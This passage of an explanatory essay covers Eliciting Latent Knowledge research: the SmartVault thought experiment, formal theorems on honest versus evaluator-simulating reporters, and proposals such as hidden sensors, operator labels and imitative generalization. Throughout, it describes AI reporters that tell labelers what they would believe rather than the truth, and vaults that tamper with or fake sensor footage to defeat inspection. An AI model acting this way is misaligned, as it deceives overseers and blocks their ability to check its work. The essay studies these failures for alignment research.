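Even if the two reporters disagree on very few plans, the disagreement matters because the planner picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose it considers a million plans, ten of which end in a swap that no labeler would notice. With the human simulator as reporter, those ten score 0.99, and the best of the others scores 0.90 because real protection sometimes fails. The planner therefore chooses one of the ten. An inspector who tested the reporter on random plans would expect to find one of the ten only once in 100,000 tries, and would probably conclude that the reporter was excellent.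 With the direct translator, the ten would score about 0.02, and the planner would choose the plan that scores 0.90.

The reporters can also disagree about safe plans. If a safe plan looks alarming to a person, the human simulator reports that the diamond is probably gone, while the direct translator reports that it is there. The planner avoids such plans because they score badly. When it selects a plan on which the reporters disagree, it therefore selects one in which the diamond is missing but looks safe.

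Training on clumsy tampering, such as a cloth over the lens, may not help either. The Alignment Research Center's prize contest for solutions to ELK listed the features that make the problem especially hard. One is that the predictor's net correctly anticipates some tampering that does not look at all suspicious in the labeler's net. Another is that, as far as people can tell, the actions behind such tampering may have nothing in common with those behind tampering they can detect. Even the first steps may be useless for any cruder trick, so a labeler could study many obvious cases without seeing anything that resembles the start of a hidden one.

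### Is this only the problem of induction?

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and in that sense the SmartVault is a case of the problem of induction. A network trained to recognise cats could fit all its training photographs and still stop recognising cats next year, yet people use such networks. If this were the whole argument, it would apply to all machine learning, and we would learn little from it about reporters in particular.

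A preference for simple rules excludes an odd rule such as the "banana" one, which needs an exception that the training data gives no reason for. The human simulator follows one procedure in every case, with no such exception. Christiano and colleagues remark that this procedure is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels, because people produced them by looking at videos. *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* also treats honest answers and predictions of human answers as two natural things for an AI to learn. Predicting human answers is even more natural if the AI's main task already requires it to predict people, since the reporter could reuse that ability.

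It is unclear which reporter a preference for simplicity would favour. The direct translator seems simpler because it only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator needs the labeler's whole model of the world. However, the translation may get longer as the predictor grows, whereas the labeler's model stays the same size. In the Game of Life, the direct translator has to store the full cell pattern of every familiar object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. Christiano and colleagues conclude that if the objects are large enough, the human simulator may be the simpler program.

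The vault also differs from the cat example in its label errors and its planner. A few mislabeled photographs give no reason to think that cats will look different next year, but a labeler's predictable mistakes are direct evidence for the human simulator. A photo app that fails on one picture in 100,000 will keep failing at about that rate if its users keep taking the same sorts of pictures, whereas the planner can make a flaw that rare the usual outcome.

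The SmartVault poses an unusually hard problem of induction. A strong enough inductive bias towards direct translation would solve it. Christiano and colleagues spend much of their report looking for ways to create that bias by penalizing features that the human simulator would have and the direct translator would not.

### "May" and "will"

The equal-loss argument shows that training may produce a human simulator even if no label is evidence against it, but not that training will do so. Networks might strongly tend to translate for reasons unrelated to the labels, and the likelihood ratio would still be 1. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. That is enough to reject the baseline under the worst-case standard, but it is little help in estimating how likely the failure is.

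Astral Codex Ten says that, given perfect answers, the AI will choose between the two rules for inscrutable reasons or "just flip a coin". The coin flip comparison is a little misleading because it suggests even odds, which the labels do not support any more than 99 to 1 in either direction.

Training might also produce a mixture of the two, such as a reporter that translates when asked where things are but simulates a person when asked whether a camera is working. The equal-loss argument applies to such mixtures too, provided they match the labels on every easy case.

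Predictable label errors strengthen the case that training will produce a human simulator, because they give the simulator a lower loss than an honest reporter. Even then, the errors must outweigh any inductive bias towards direct translation, and gradient descent must find the rule with the lower loss, which the difference in loss does not guarantee.

Researchers disagree about what to expect. *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* reports, from seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, that a large share of the optimists expect to find some way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly, while many alignment researchers are very sceptical of the whole approach. The post takes a middle position, that researchers should look for the simplest case in which the problem is hard before declaring it hard. The Alignment Research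 Center was also cautious when it announced its contest, saying that such failures "may or may not come up in practice".

Friedl and colleagues prove a version of both claims under explicit assumptions. Their theorems show that a model trained on perfect labels can still be dishonest, and that it will be dishonest if the labels contain mistakes it can learn to predict.

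## Can the argument be proved?

Friedl and colleagues prove their version with causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net whose chance nodes stand for facts about the world, with added decision nodes for what an AI chooses and utility nodes for its reward. One of their examples is the AI that answers questions about weather reports. In a simple diagram of this example, the temperature and the report are chance nodes, the AI's answer is a decision node and its reward is a utility node. Arrows run from the temperature to the report, from the report to the answer and from the answer to the reward.

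The developers can add an arrow from the temperature to the reward by rewarding the AI for correct answers, but only if they can observe the temperature, for example with a thermometer. In the SmartVault, the missing arrow would run from the diamond to the reporter's score. The diamond affects the score only through the footage and what the labeler concludes from it.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

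Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the environment as it really is and another for the AI's own model of it. If *Y* is the fact in question, the answer *y* is truthful when *Y* = *y* in the real environment. It is honest when no other value is more probable in the AI's model:

Prₐ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Prₐ(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′

Here Prₐ is a probability in the AI's model and *o* is everything the AI observes when it answers. If the predictor assigns a 2% probability to the diamond being in the vault, the honest answer is "no". If it assigns 51% or 99%, the honest answer is "yes". The definition treats 51% and 99% the same because Friedl and colleagues want to cover language models, which usually state facts instead of listing probabilities.

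A football referee can be honest without being truthful in two ways. The first is to lack the information to do better. If linesmen are right about offside 99% of the time, a referee who relies on them will sometimes repeat a wrong call. The second is to have the information but a bad model of the situation. A referee with perfect linesmen may disallow a good goal because of a mistaken belief that they take bribes.

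By Theorem 4.1, if an AI's observations settle the question and it performs well enough across a wide range of changes to its environment, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that an agent with low regret under a large family of changes must have an approximately correct causal model of its environment. An agent's regret is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt recover the model by varying the probability of a change until the agent switches decisions. Suppose a reporter answers "yes" whenever it gives the diamond more than an even chance of being there. Somebody tells it that a thief will remove the diamond with probability *p*, and it switches to "no" when *p* reaches 0.375. Its original estimate *q* must satisfy (1 − 0.375)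 × *q* = 0.5, so *q* was 0.8.

The error in the recovered model is roughly proportional to the regret when the regret is small. The rest of the proof takes four steps:

1. If the observations settle the question, the true value has probability 1 in the real environment and every other value has probability 0.
2. The AI's probabilities differ from these by at most *Cδ*, where *δ* is its regret and *C* is a constant that depends on the environment.
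3. The AI therefore gives the true value at least 1 − *Cδ* and any other value at most *Cδ*.
4. Once *Cδ* is below one half, the true value is the AI's best guess.

With *C* = 20 and a regret of 0.01, for instance, the truth gets at least 0.8.

Developers who can check every answer can therefore reward honesty by rewarding truth. But they also need honest answers to questions they cannot check, which makes ELK different from older ways of drawing out private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. A solution to ELK has to leave the AI honest after training, when an answer may bring no reward.

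### Goals that training cannot tell apart

An AI that does well in training can go wrong later without becoming less competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies this in agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent might still avoid obstacles skilfully in a new setting but head for the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to any kind of machine learning. Under its definition, the system is able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition does not require the system to represent either goal internally.

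Friedl and colleagues put this into their diagrams by defining an agent as a function that takes a distribution of situations and returns a policy. The agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. It misgeneralizes if it is robustly capable under the training objective *U* in training, but on new distributions it is robustly capable under a different objective *U*′ and does very badly under *U*.

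They also define a training strategy as an objective that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that trains an initial agent on the data.

Lemma 1 then gives conditions under which misgeneralization is possible. Suppose *U* and *U*′ have the same optimal policies on every training distribution, but on some other distribution every policy that is optimal for *U*′ performs very poorly according to *U*. Then a training strategy that may return any agent that is robustly capable in training may return one that misgeneralizes. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues take an agent that is optimal for *U*′ everywhere. The strategy may return this agent because it is also optimal for *U* on the training distributions, but it performs very poorly according to *U* on the other distribution.

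### The engineer and the code

In the vault, the competing objectives are to match the truth and to match the labeler. Friedl and colleagues add to the diagram an evaluator, which can be a person or any other mechanism that marks the AI's answers. The AI earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is their term for an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

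Invented numbers can illustrate how the objectives lead to different results in the example of the engineer who labels code. Suppose the engineer labels 200 training snippets. The developers later test both the model that predicts the code and the model that predicts the engineer on 100 adversarial snippets. Of these, 40 contain a bug the engineer would miss.

| Snippets | Marked by | Model that predicts the code | Model that predicts the engineer |
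|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in training, all labeled correctly | The engineer | 200 | 200 |
| 200 in training, 3 with a bug the engineer always misses | The engineer | 197 | 200 |
| 100 adversarial | The truth | 100 | 60 |

Theorem 5.2, illustrated in the top row, covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof shows that Lemma 1 applies. On the training distributions, the evaluator's best guess is always the truth, so both objectives reward the same policies. Where the evaluator errs on another distribution, one objective gives 1 to the truthful answer and 0 to the evaluator's answer, and the other reverses these scores. Lemma 1 also requires the objectives to differ a lot on that distribution, which they do if the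 errors are common there. In the vault, the planner makes errors common by searching for them.

The middle row illustrates Theorem 5.1, which states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer misses one kind of bug 60% of the time. When the AI sees that bug, its average reward is 0.6 for answering "correct" and 0.4 for answering "incorrect". If the engineer misses the bug only 40% of the time, the honest answer has the higher average reward, so the mistake is not learnable.

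In the proof of Theorem 5.1, a robustly capable AI follows the best policy, which on a learnable mistake is to give the evaluator's answer. By Theorem 4.1, this answer is not the AI's own best guess, so the AI is dishonest.

That last step needs more than robust capability in training. Theorem 4.1 requires low regret across a much larger family of changes, as well as observations that are enough to answer the question. Without these conditions, the AI's own model might contain the same mistake as the engineer's, in which case its wrong answer would be honest. Theorem 5.1 is therefore safest to read as a claim about an AI that knows better than its evaluator, which is the case that matters for ELK.

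### The vault in the same terms

| In the diagrams | In the SmartVault |
|---|---|
| Real environment | The vault, the thieves and the diamond as they are |
| The AI's own model | The predictor's account of what happened |
| *Y* | Whether the diamond is on its pedestal |
| *o* | The footage and the actions |
| Decision | The reporter's answer |
| Evaluator | The labeler |
| Training distributions | The easy cases |
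| New distribution | The plans that the planner picks |
| Honest agent | The direct translator |
| Evaluation simulator | The human simulator |

In the diagrams, the predictor and the reporter are a single agent, while in ARC's version the predictor learns from footage and only the reporter learns from labels. This changes what counts as evidence that the AI knows something. By Theorem 4.1, good answers imply that the AI has an accurate model. Christiano and colleagues instead infer knowledge from the predictor's forecasts, so they do not need the reporter to have answered anything well.

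### Is it really impossible?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves less than its title suggests. Theorem 5.2 shows only that a certain kind of training is not guaranteed to produce an honest agent. Like the informal argument, it does not show how likely dishonesty is.

Much also depends on how Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent". They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. A strategy that always produced honest reporters would still be indifferent if the developers didn't know that it did. The step from "indifferent" to "may output the simulator" is therefore almost automatic. It is harder to show that the evaluation simulator does perfectly in training, and the proof does show this.

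The paper's abstract states the result for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. This is broader than Theorem 5.2, because a strategy can depend only on behaviour and still favour some optimal agents over others. There is evidence that training methods do this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents in small games where an intended goal and a proxy goal require the same behaviour on some levels and different behaviour on others. In two of the three games, every training method did well on the levels where the goals agree. Which goal the agents pursued on the other levels depended on the training method and the mix of levels. But that mix could include levels where the goals differ, scored by the intended goal. A labeler who cannot see hidden thefts cannot provide those scores.

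*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* appeared two months after the theorem and, though not a reply to it, also bears on whether training is indifferent. It cites evidence that networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, though for ELK it is unclear which reporter is simpler. In the paper's own arithmetic experiment, the researchers trained a language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. The reward partly favoured agreeing with the user, and each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, which described a strict evaluator. In six of nine runs that differed only in their random seed, the model followed the label strongly, while in the other three it kept agreeing with users who were wrong. The same training strategy can evidently produce quite different agents,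 although those three runs may simply have learned the task less well, which would make them weak evidence about a choice between equally good agents.

Watching how an AI behaves in training may not show developers which goal it has learned. Even when the goal is known, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that there are limits to how well an observer can use an AI's past behaviour to predict what it will do in new situations. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, and two models of the disease that both fit its training data. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure has improved because of a second drug. In one model, treatment 1 works for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has, so they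 cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

If the AI may also have learned a different goal, the observer can infer nothing about new situations without assuming some link between that goal and the training objective. Bellot and colleagues try assuming that when the official measure counts a patient as healthy, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. This narrows the range of preferences the AI could have, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

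Theorem 5.2 covers only training on the evaluator's verdicts, so it does not apply to methods that use the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, as a source of feedback. But methods that use internals could still produce a dishonest reporter. The Alignment Research Center discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The human simulator would lose out to the direct translator under this scheme, because it gives the same answer whenever two worlds look alike. However, another bad reporter could do very well. It would use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible given the video, then answer as if that world were real.

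### What the proofs assume

Several assumptions make the theorems possible:

- **Shared variables.** The AI's model has the same variables as the real environment, so it includes one for the diamond, and each question refers clearly to one of them. A predictor with alien concepts does not fit this description.
- **Correct observation.** The AI is never wrong about what it observes, only about what it infers.
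- **An evaluator with the right model.** The evaluator may lack information but reasons from a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call this overly optimistic. A labeler with false beliefs would make further mistakes, and the AI could learn to predict some of those too.
- **Answers that change nothing else.** The results taken from Richens and Everitt apply when the agent's decision affects its reward only directly, not by changing the world first. This suits a reporter that answers questions about old recordings. It does not suit one whose answers help the planner decide what the vault does next.
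- **No finely tuned environments.** The same results hold for "almost all" environments. They can fail if, for example, a variable changes how widely the reward varies but never its average, because the agent's choices would then reveal nothing about that variable.
- **Optimal behaviour.** A robustly capable agent always gives the answer with the highest expected reward.

The assumption of optimal behaviour matters most for Theorem 5.1. In the code example, the model that predicts the code scores 197 out of 200, so it is not robustly capable and the theorem does not apply to it. Real training often stops short of a perfect score, and it could stop at that model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* points out that strong language models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some but not all of the weaker model's errors. An optimal strong model would have copied every error it could learn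 to predict.

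## Would better labels settle which reporter is learned?

Someone could open the vault and look for the diamond. As a way to guard it, checking in person only adds one more sensor, but the check could improve the reporter's training by supplying a correct label for a case on which the two reporters disagree.

In the hidden swap from the variant of the miniature vault, an inspector tests the stone on the pedestal, finds that it is a replica and labels the case "no". The human simulator gave that answer a probability of 0.01 and the direct translator gave it 0.98, so this case multiplies the odds in the translator's favour by 98.

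### Hidden cameras and imaginary ones

Developers can get a similar benefit more easily by holding out a sensor. They install a second camera, leave its footage out of the predictor's forecasts, and show that footage only to the labelers. The planner scores plans by the first camera's forecast, so fooling the second camera doesn't raise a plan's score. If a plan tampers with the first camera's feed, the second may still show an empty pedestal.

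Some plans fool the hidden camera even though they weren't designed to. For example, a robber who wants to avoid detection can leave a replica of the diamond on the pedestal, which fools every camera in the room. The hidden camera also becomes less informative each time the developers act on what it shows. If they redesign the vault whenever it reveals a theft and stop when it reveals none, they may end up with a vault where the camera can't detect thefts.

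The Alignment Research Center worries more that the reporter could learn to predict the readings of every sensor, including the hidden one, and then answer as a person who had seen them all would. That may take little more computation than simulating a person with one camera. The AI might detect the extra sensor or guess its position from the developers' past behavior. If it was uncertain about the sensor, it could assume a plausible one and predict its reading.

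A reporter can also fit labels from inspections by predicting what the inspector would find. In the replica case, it would predict that the inspector finds a fake, answer "no", and score as well as the direct translator. This reporter is much better than the original human simulator because it reports any theft that an inspection would uncover, unless it has also learned to tell which cases nobody will inspect. It still fails on plans that would also fool the inspector.

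Another proposal replaces the hidden camera with thousands of imaginary ones. The developers install real sensors in random places and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They then have the model predict readings for sensors they never built, and show the results to the labelers. However, every description in training belonged to a real sensor. If the model can distinguish imaginary sensors from real ones, it might treat the description of an imaginary sensor as evidence that something odd has happened to the data, and base its prediction on that. It is also unclear what the correct reading for an imaginary sensor would be. If the vault tampers with every sensor it finds, the sensor would have shown a doctored image had it been built.

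The Alignment Research Center argues that the vault could defeat inspection by tampering with its sensors without losing its own ability to act. By the time it does so, it might be acting through other tools or copies of itself. It might also doctor the video so that it looks innocent to people but still carries the information the vault needs, in details they would not notice. In the extreme case that the center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* allows, the vault has disconnected the cameras and actuators from the world and attached them to a convincing simulation, so nothing the owner does afterwards can reveal the theft.

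An inspector could also examine the plan instead of the room, by testing slightly altered versions and treating it as a warning if any of them would make the camera show something physically impossible. This fails if the plan is brittle. In the Alignment Research Center's example, the vault begins by installing a device that cuts power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing action 34,279 to expose the forgery triggers the device, so no tampering happens.

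### Labels from the person who ran the vault

A person who runs the vault can know the truth before the event, while an inspector learns it afterward. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the actuators and try to fool other people who watch the recording. The operator then labels the case instead of leaving that to the observers.

Suppose a person looking for software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera could think of 100. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer studies the video and the actions, thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them and concludes that the camera is sound. If each vulnerability is equally likely to come to mind, an observer who thinks of three will miss the one the operator used 97% of the time, and a reporter that simulates the observer would get those recordings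 wrong.

The direct translator gets these cases right whenever the predictor has correctly inferred what the operator did. It does slightly worse when the predictor also fails to detect the operator's trick, but still far better than the simulated observer. If these were the only two candidates, operator labels would be enough to select the direct translator.

However, the operator's trick was still a human idea, and the observer would have understood it if the operator had explained it. A reporter could therefore check all 100 vulnerabilities, which no observer has time to do, using only concepts that people already have. It would notice number 9 and agree with the operator's label.

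Such a reporter cannot be perfect. For instance, an operator could encrypt a message that an equally clever observer might need exponentially long to recover. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine a reporter that makes the best inference it can from the predicted video. They argue that it would miss the operator's tricks only when the predictor missed them too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal picture after an attack on the camera's software, it must have identified the vulnerability, so a reporter that searches with similar skill should also find it.

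They acknowledge that this step can be challenged. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, whereas the other reporter has to find the vulnerability again from the video and the actions. If that search takes enough computation, training might favour the translator. The counterexample therefore works only if rediscovering the operators' tricks takes fairly little computation.

Once the planner takes over, it may find a 101st vulnerability. In Christiano and colleagues' example, it exploits transistor physics that no person understands to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the reporter limited to human concepts would not, because an operator who took the same actions could only have found them by luck and would be as surprised as anyone by the result.

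A very good simulator of operators might realise that no operator would stumble on such an improbable plan. Christiano and colleagues concede this but doubt it would help. A reporter that looked for the likeliest explanation might conclude that somebody had assassinated the operator and that a more intelligent AI was now supplying the labels. It would then predict the AI's answers instead of the operator's.

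### Labels from people with AI assistants

If the remaining thefts depend on facts that people don't know, the developers could try to teach people those facts. People can extend their concepts by studying and by testing hypotheses, both of which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science." They suppose that AI assistants could speed this up enormously. An operator who had learned the new transistor physics could use vulnerability 101 deliberately and label the result correctly. A reporter limited to the old concepts would then get that case wrong in training.

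The assistants could be untrustworthy. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep them honest, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by dividing them among AI assistants. Both are meant to break a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check. After spending some time on the possible obstacles to these methods, Christiano considered the most severe to be those that remain even when the methods work as intended, so the report assumes that the methods work.

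The remaining obstacle is the computation that explanation requires. Gradient descent keeps whatever changes improve the forecasts, whether or not anyone understands them, while science makes changes that people can follow. The two may not acquire the same knowledge from the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train.

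Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, and that training assistants able to teach people everything it knows would take 1,000. A solution to ELK may use only a little more computation than the predictor alone requires, say 10 extra units. Assistants trained with those 10 units will teach people some of what the predictor knows, and a reporter that makes the best use of those lessons can fit every label. That reporter will miss any tampering that relies on facts the assistants did not teach. The Alignment Research Center expects that people could eventually understand those facts, but not within the computation allowed.

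A builder could refute this counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, about as efficiently. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would be a legitimate reply, though they did not see how to argue for it.

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* raises a different objection. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, also called iterated amplification.) The post argues that cost is the only counterexample the report develops against debate and amplification, and that cost hardly matters to someone guarding a single diamond. In its comic dialogue, the owner of a robbed SmartVault had told friends that they were wasting their money by paying five times as much for a vault based on debate. The post argues that a sensible designer would insist on enough computation for a reliable reporter, or let AI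 systems debate the vault's actions in the first place.

This is a fair criticism of the story, since one owner's diamond is no less safe because a neighbour has a cheaper vault. The budget matters in the situation the vault represents, where a developer who pays for honest answers may lose to one who does not, and *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* agrees that cost could be crucial there. The objection still shows that the size of the extra cost matters, because many developers might pay twice as much for a system they could trust, but few would pay a thousand times as much. Christiano and colleagues say only that the cost could be much higher, so their argument does not establish whether a developer could afford the honest system.

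### Labels from people with a new model of the world

If gradient descent learns more cheaply than science does, perhaps people could adopt what it finds. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which Christiano and colleagues describe as speculative. It has three parts:

1. Define a space of possible changes to the human's Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a person with AI assistants would make after adopting any given change.
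3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable.

In symbols, the search looks for the change *c* that maximizes

log Pr(*data* | *c*) + log Pr(*c*),

where the first term measures how well a person would forecast the recordings after adopting *c*, and the second how plausible the person finds *c* to begin with. A person who has adopted the winning change then operates the vault and labels the results. If all goes well, this person knows everything about the vault that the predictor could have learned for the same computation. A reporter limited to what science could teach within the budget would then make mistakes in training.

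The developers hope that the winning change will add to the human's net and leave the familiar parts unchanged. For example, it might explain how transistors behave while "diamond" and "robber" keep their meanings. But the search selects for good forecasts of video, and a net can forecast video without representing a diamond.

In an example with invented numbers, one change adds the physics of transistors and keeps every familiar object. It improves the forecasts by 40 bits and loses 10 for implausibility, for a score of 30. Another change replaces all the objects with variables that no one has a name for. It improves the forecasts by 500 bits and loses 200, for a score of 300, so the search selects it. A person using this net could forecast the footage very well but couldn't tell whether the diamond was in the room. It would be worse if the net kept a variable called "diamond" whose meaning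 had changed without anyone noticing, because people would keep labeling without realizing that their labels no longer described the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as a dead end. They compare it to a case where aliens who are simulating our universe give us the simulation's code and the program that turns the simulation into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but once people had it, they could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to tables, people and diamonds. The right correspondence might "click into place" within a few years.

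They want a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any net that a breaker might propose, not just the hope that people would recognise it. Without such a procedure, the developers still have their original problem.

### Does a gap always remain?

Each improvement turns some hard cases into easy ones, but in each counterexample a more capable simulator fits the new labels and the labelers still can't recognise some tampering. This pattern holds only if the improved labelers miss some tampering that the predictor anticipates, and if simulating them is easier to learn than translating. The worst-case standard lets the breaker assume both conditions.

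Suppose that training picks the reporter with the shortest description among those that fit all the labels, and that the direct translator takes 5,000 bits to describe (an invented number).

| Labeler that the reporter simulates | Length of the simulator | Hidden thefts it misses per million plans |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 2,000 bits | 10 |
| Operator | 3,000 bits | 3 |
| Operator with AI assistants | 6,000 bits | 1 |

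With an observer's labels, training picks the 2,000-bit simulator. Operator labels rule that one out, but training then picks the 3,000-bit simulator, which is still shorter than the translator. This reporter misses three thefts instead of ten, which helps little if the planner searches a million plans and picks one of the three. With labels from an assisted operator, both simulators make mistakes in training, so training picks the translator as the shortest reporter left, even though one kind of theft still fools the labelers.

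If the translator took 50,000 bits, training would produce the 6,000-bit simulator, and the planner would find the last theft. But if that simulator caught everything the planner could find, it would not matter which reporter the network learned. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a simulator of well-assisted people might be too slow or complex for training to select it, or might even answer every question correctly, but it asks anyone who relies on either possibility to show why it would hold. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem for perfect training labels does not fill this gap in the argument, because it assumes an evaluator who makes mistakes somewhere outside training.

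The report's counterexample to AI assistance depends on the compute limit, but removing that limit would not prove that assistance works. Even with unlimited help, people might never learn certain facts, and they could label only a finite number of cases.

Contestants also proposed going beyond the best available labeler by training a model on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on up to *H*(*N*), in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replies that the model might learn some later evaluator *H*(*M*), which is better than any in the data but still fallible. If the developers tag each judgment with its evaluator's number, the model might learn how the judgments for each tag were produced. It would then treat a tag beyond anything that process could have produced as an accident, and its answer could be anything.

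Simulated vaults provide correct labels without a labeler, since the programmers know where the diamond is. If the simulations were realistic and varied enough, a reporter trained on them might also answer honestly in the real world. The Alignment Research Center considers such simulations too difficult to build. A predictor trained only on crude simulations would forecast the real world badly, and one trained on both might have a reporter that translates in simulation and does something else in a real vault. Learned simulators could be more realistic, but then the programmers would need to elicit the simulator's knowledge of where the diamond was.

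### Penalties instead of labels

The Alignment Research Center suspects that better data alone cannot solve ELK, and that training must also take account of the reporter's internal structure. Christiano and colleagues consider five penalties that might count against a human simulator, and describe how each could fail. A penalty on complexity fails if the predictor is so large that translating it takes a longer program than simulating a person. A penalty on computation fails for a similar reason, unless developers can find questions that force the simulator into difficult inference, which Christiano and colleagues leave open as a possibility. A penalty on using variables that the predictor computes late, such as the finished video, can fail if a robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal, because the predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes what will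 happen. A penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors fails if the simulator checks for the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other. The last penalty, on answers that are inconsistent across cases, fails if the simulator learns to look consistent, though Christiano and colleagues call their argument against it "very far from watertight". None of the five is enough in the worst case, but by the end of their report they were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones.

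## What does the setup assume about the predictor?

Whether a penalty works depends on what happens inside the predictor, and the SmartVault story makes several assumptions about this. The predictor's knowledge includes the tampering and can be translated into human concepts. The predictor reasons like a Bayes net and has no aims of its own. Its forecasts and the reporter's answers come from separate outputs.

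### Does an accurate forecast require knowledge?

Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that didn't know about the tampering could not have forecast the camera's picture once it no longer showed the room. The argument is convincing when the tampering produces a picture nobody would otherwise expect. If a robber lifts the diamond off its pedestal and the next frame still shows a diamond, something must have led the predictor to forecast one.

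The argument is weaker for a swap that happens between two frames. A predictor following the crude rule that the pedestal will look the way it did a moment ago would forecast this heist perfectly without representing the robber. A single correct forecast is therefore poor evidence of knowledge. To count as knowing about the swap, the predictor must also be right where this rule fails, such as when a robber drops the replica, and its forecasts must depend on something in its computation that reflects the swap.

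The informal criteria for knowledge that Christiano and colleagues offer rule out the crude rule. Some concern the question, which must be plain, and the AI's grasp of the words in it. The others concern how the fact figures in the AI's main task:

- The best forecast depends on the fact, so a predictor that got the fact wrong would do much worse.
- Some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the network has a lower loss because it does.
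- On the input in question, and because of that feature, the forecast has a much lower loss than it would have if the other answer were true.

Suppose the question is whether a replica will be on the pedestal after the robber takes the diamond. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 to the camera showing a diamond, which in effect assigns a high probability to the replica. The robber leaves a replica, so the camera shows a diamond and the loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. Had the robber left nothing, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal and the loss would have been −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6.

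The result is less clear if the question is whether the real diamond is on the pedestal. The camera would also have shown a diamond if the robber had never come, so the forecast does just as well in that case. Christiano and colleagues require only "some kind of counterfactual" and do not specify which one. They also do not know how to test the criteria on an arbitrary network, and claim only that an example clearly meeting all of them is compelling evidence that a training method has failed.

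### Theorems about world models

A more general argument would derive knowledge from competence. Richens and Everitt's theorem, which Friedl and colleagues use in their proof, does this for agents that cope with a large family of changes to their environment. The theorem covers prediction tasks, and the causal model it recovers includes relations between variables the agent never observes. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

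This is close to what the vault needs, but the theorem's condition is strict. The agent has to do well under every local change to every variable in the environment, and a predictor trained on ordinary recordings may not. The theorem also covers only variables that affect the agent's score, directly or through other variables. A predictor's score depends on the footage, so the theorem can imply that it models the swap but not where the robber later sells the diamond. Richens and Everitt add that an agent with an incentive to learn a causal model may still fail to learn one, because the training data may not contain enough information to identify it.

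Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, derive a similar result for agents that pursue multi-step goals. They extract a model from such an agent by giving it a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, before trying a lock 100 times, an agent must commit either to the lock jamming at most *k* times or to it jamming more than *k* times. A competent agent commits to the more likely outcome. If it switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 30, its policy implies that the lock jams about 30% of the time.

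The guarantee weakens for rare events. If *P* is the true probability of an event, *n* the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle and *δ* its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

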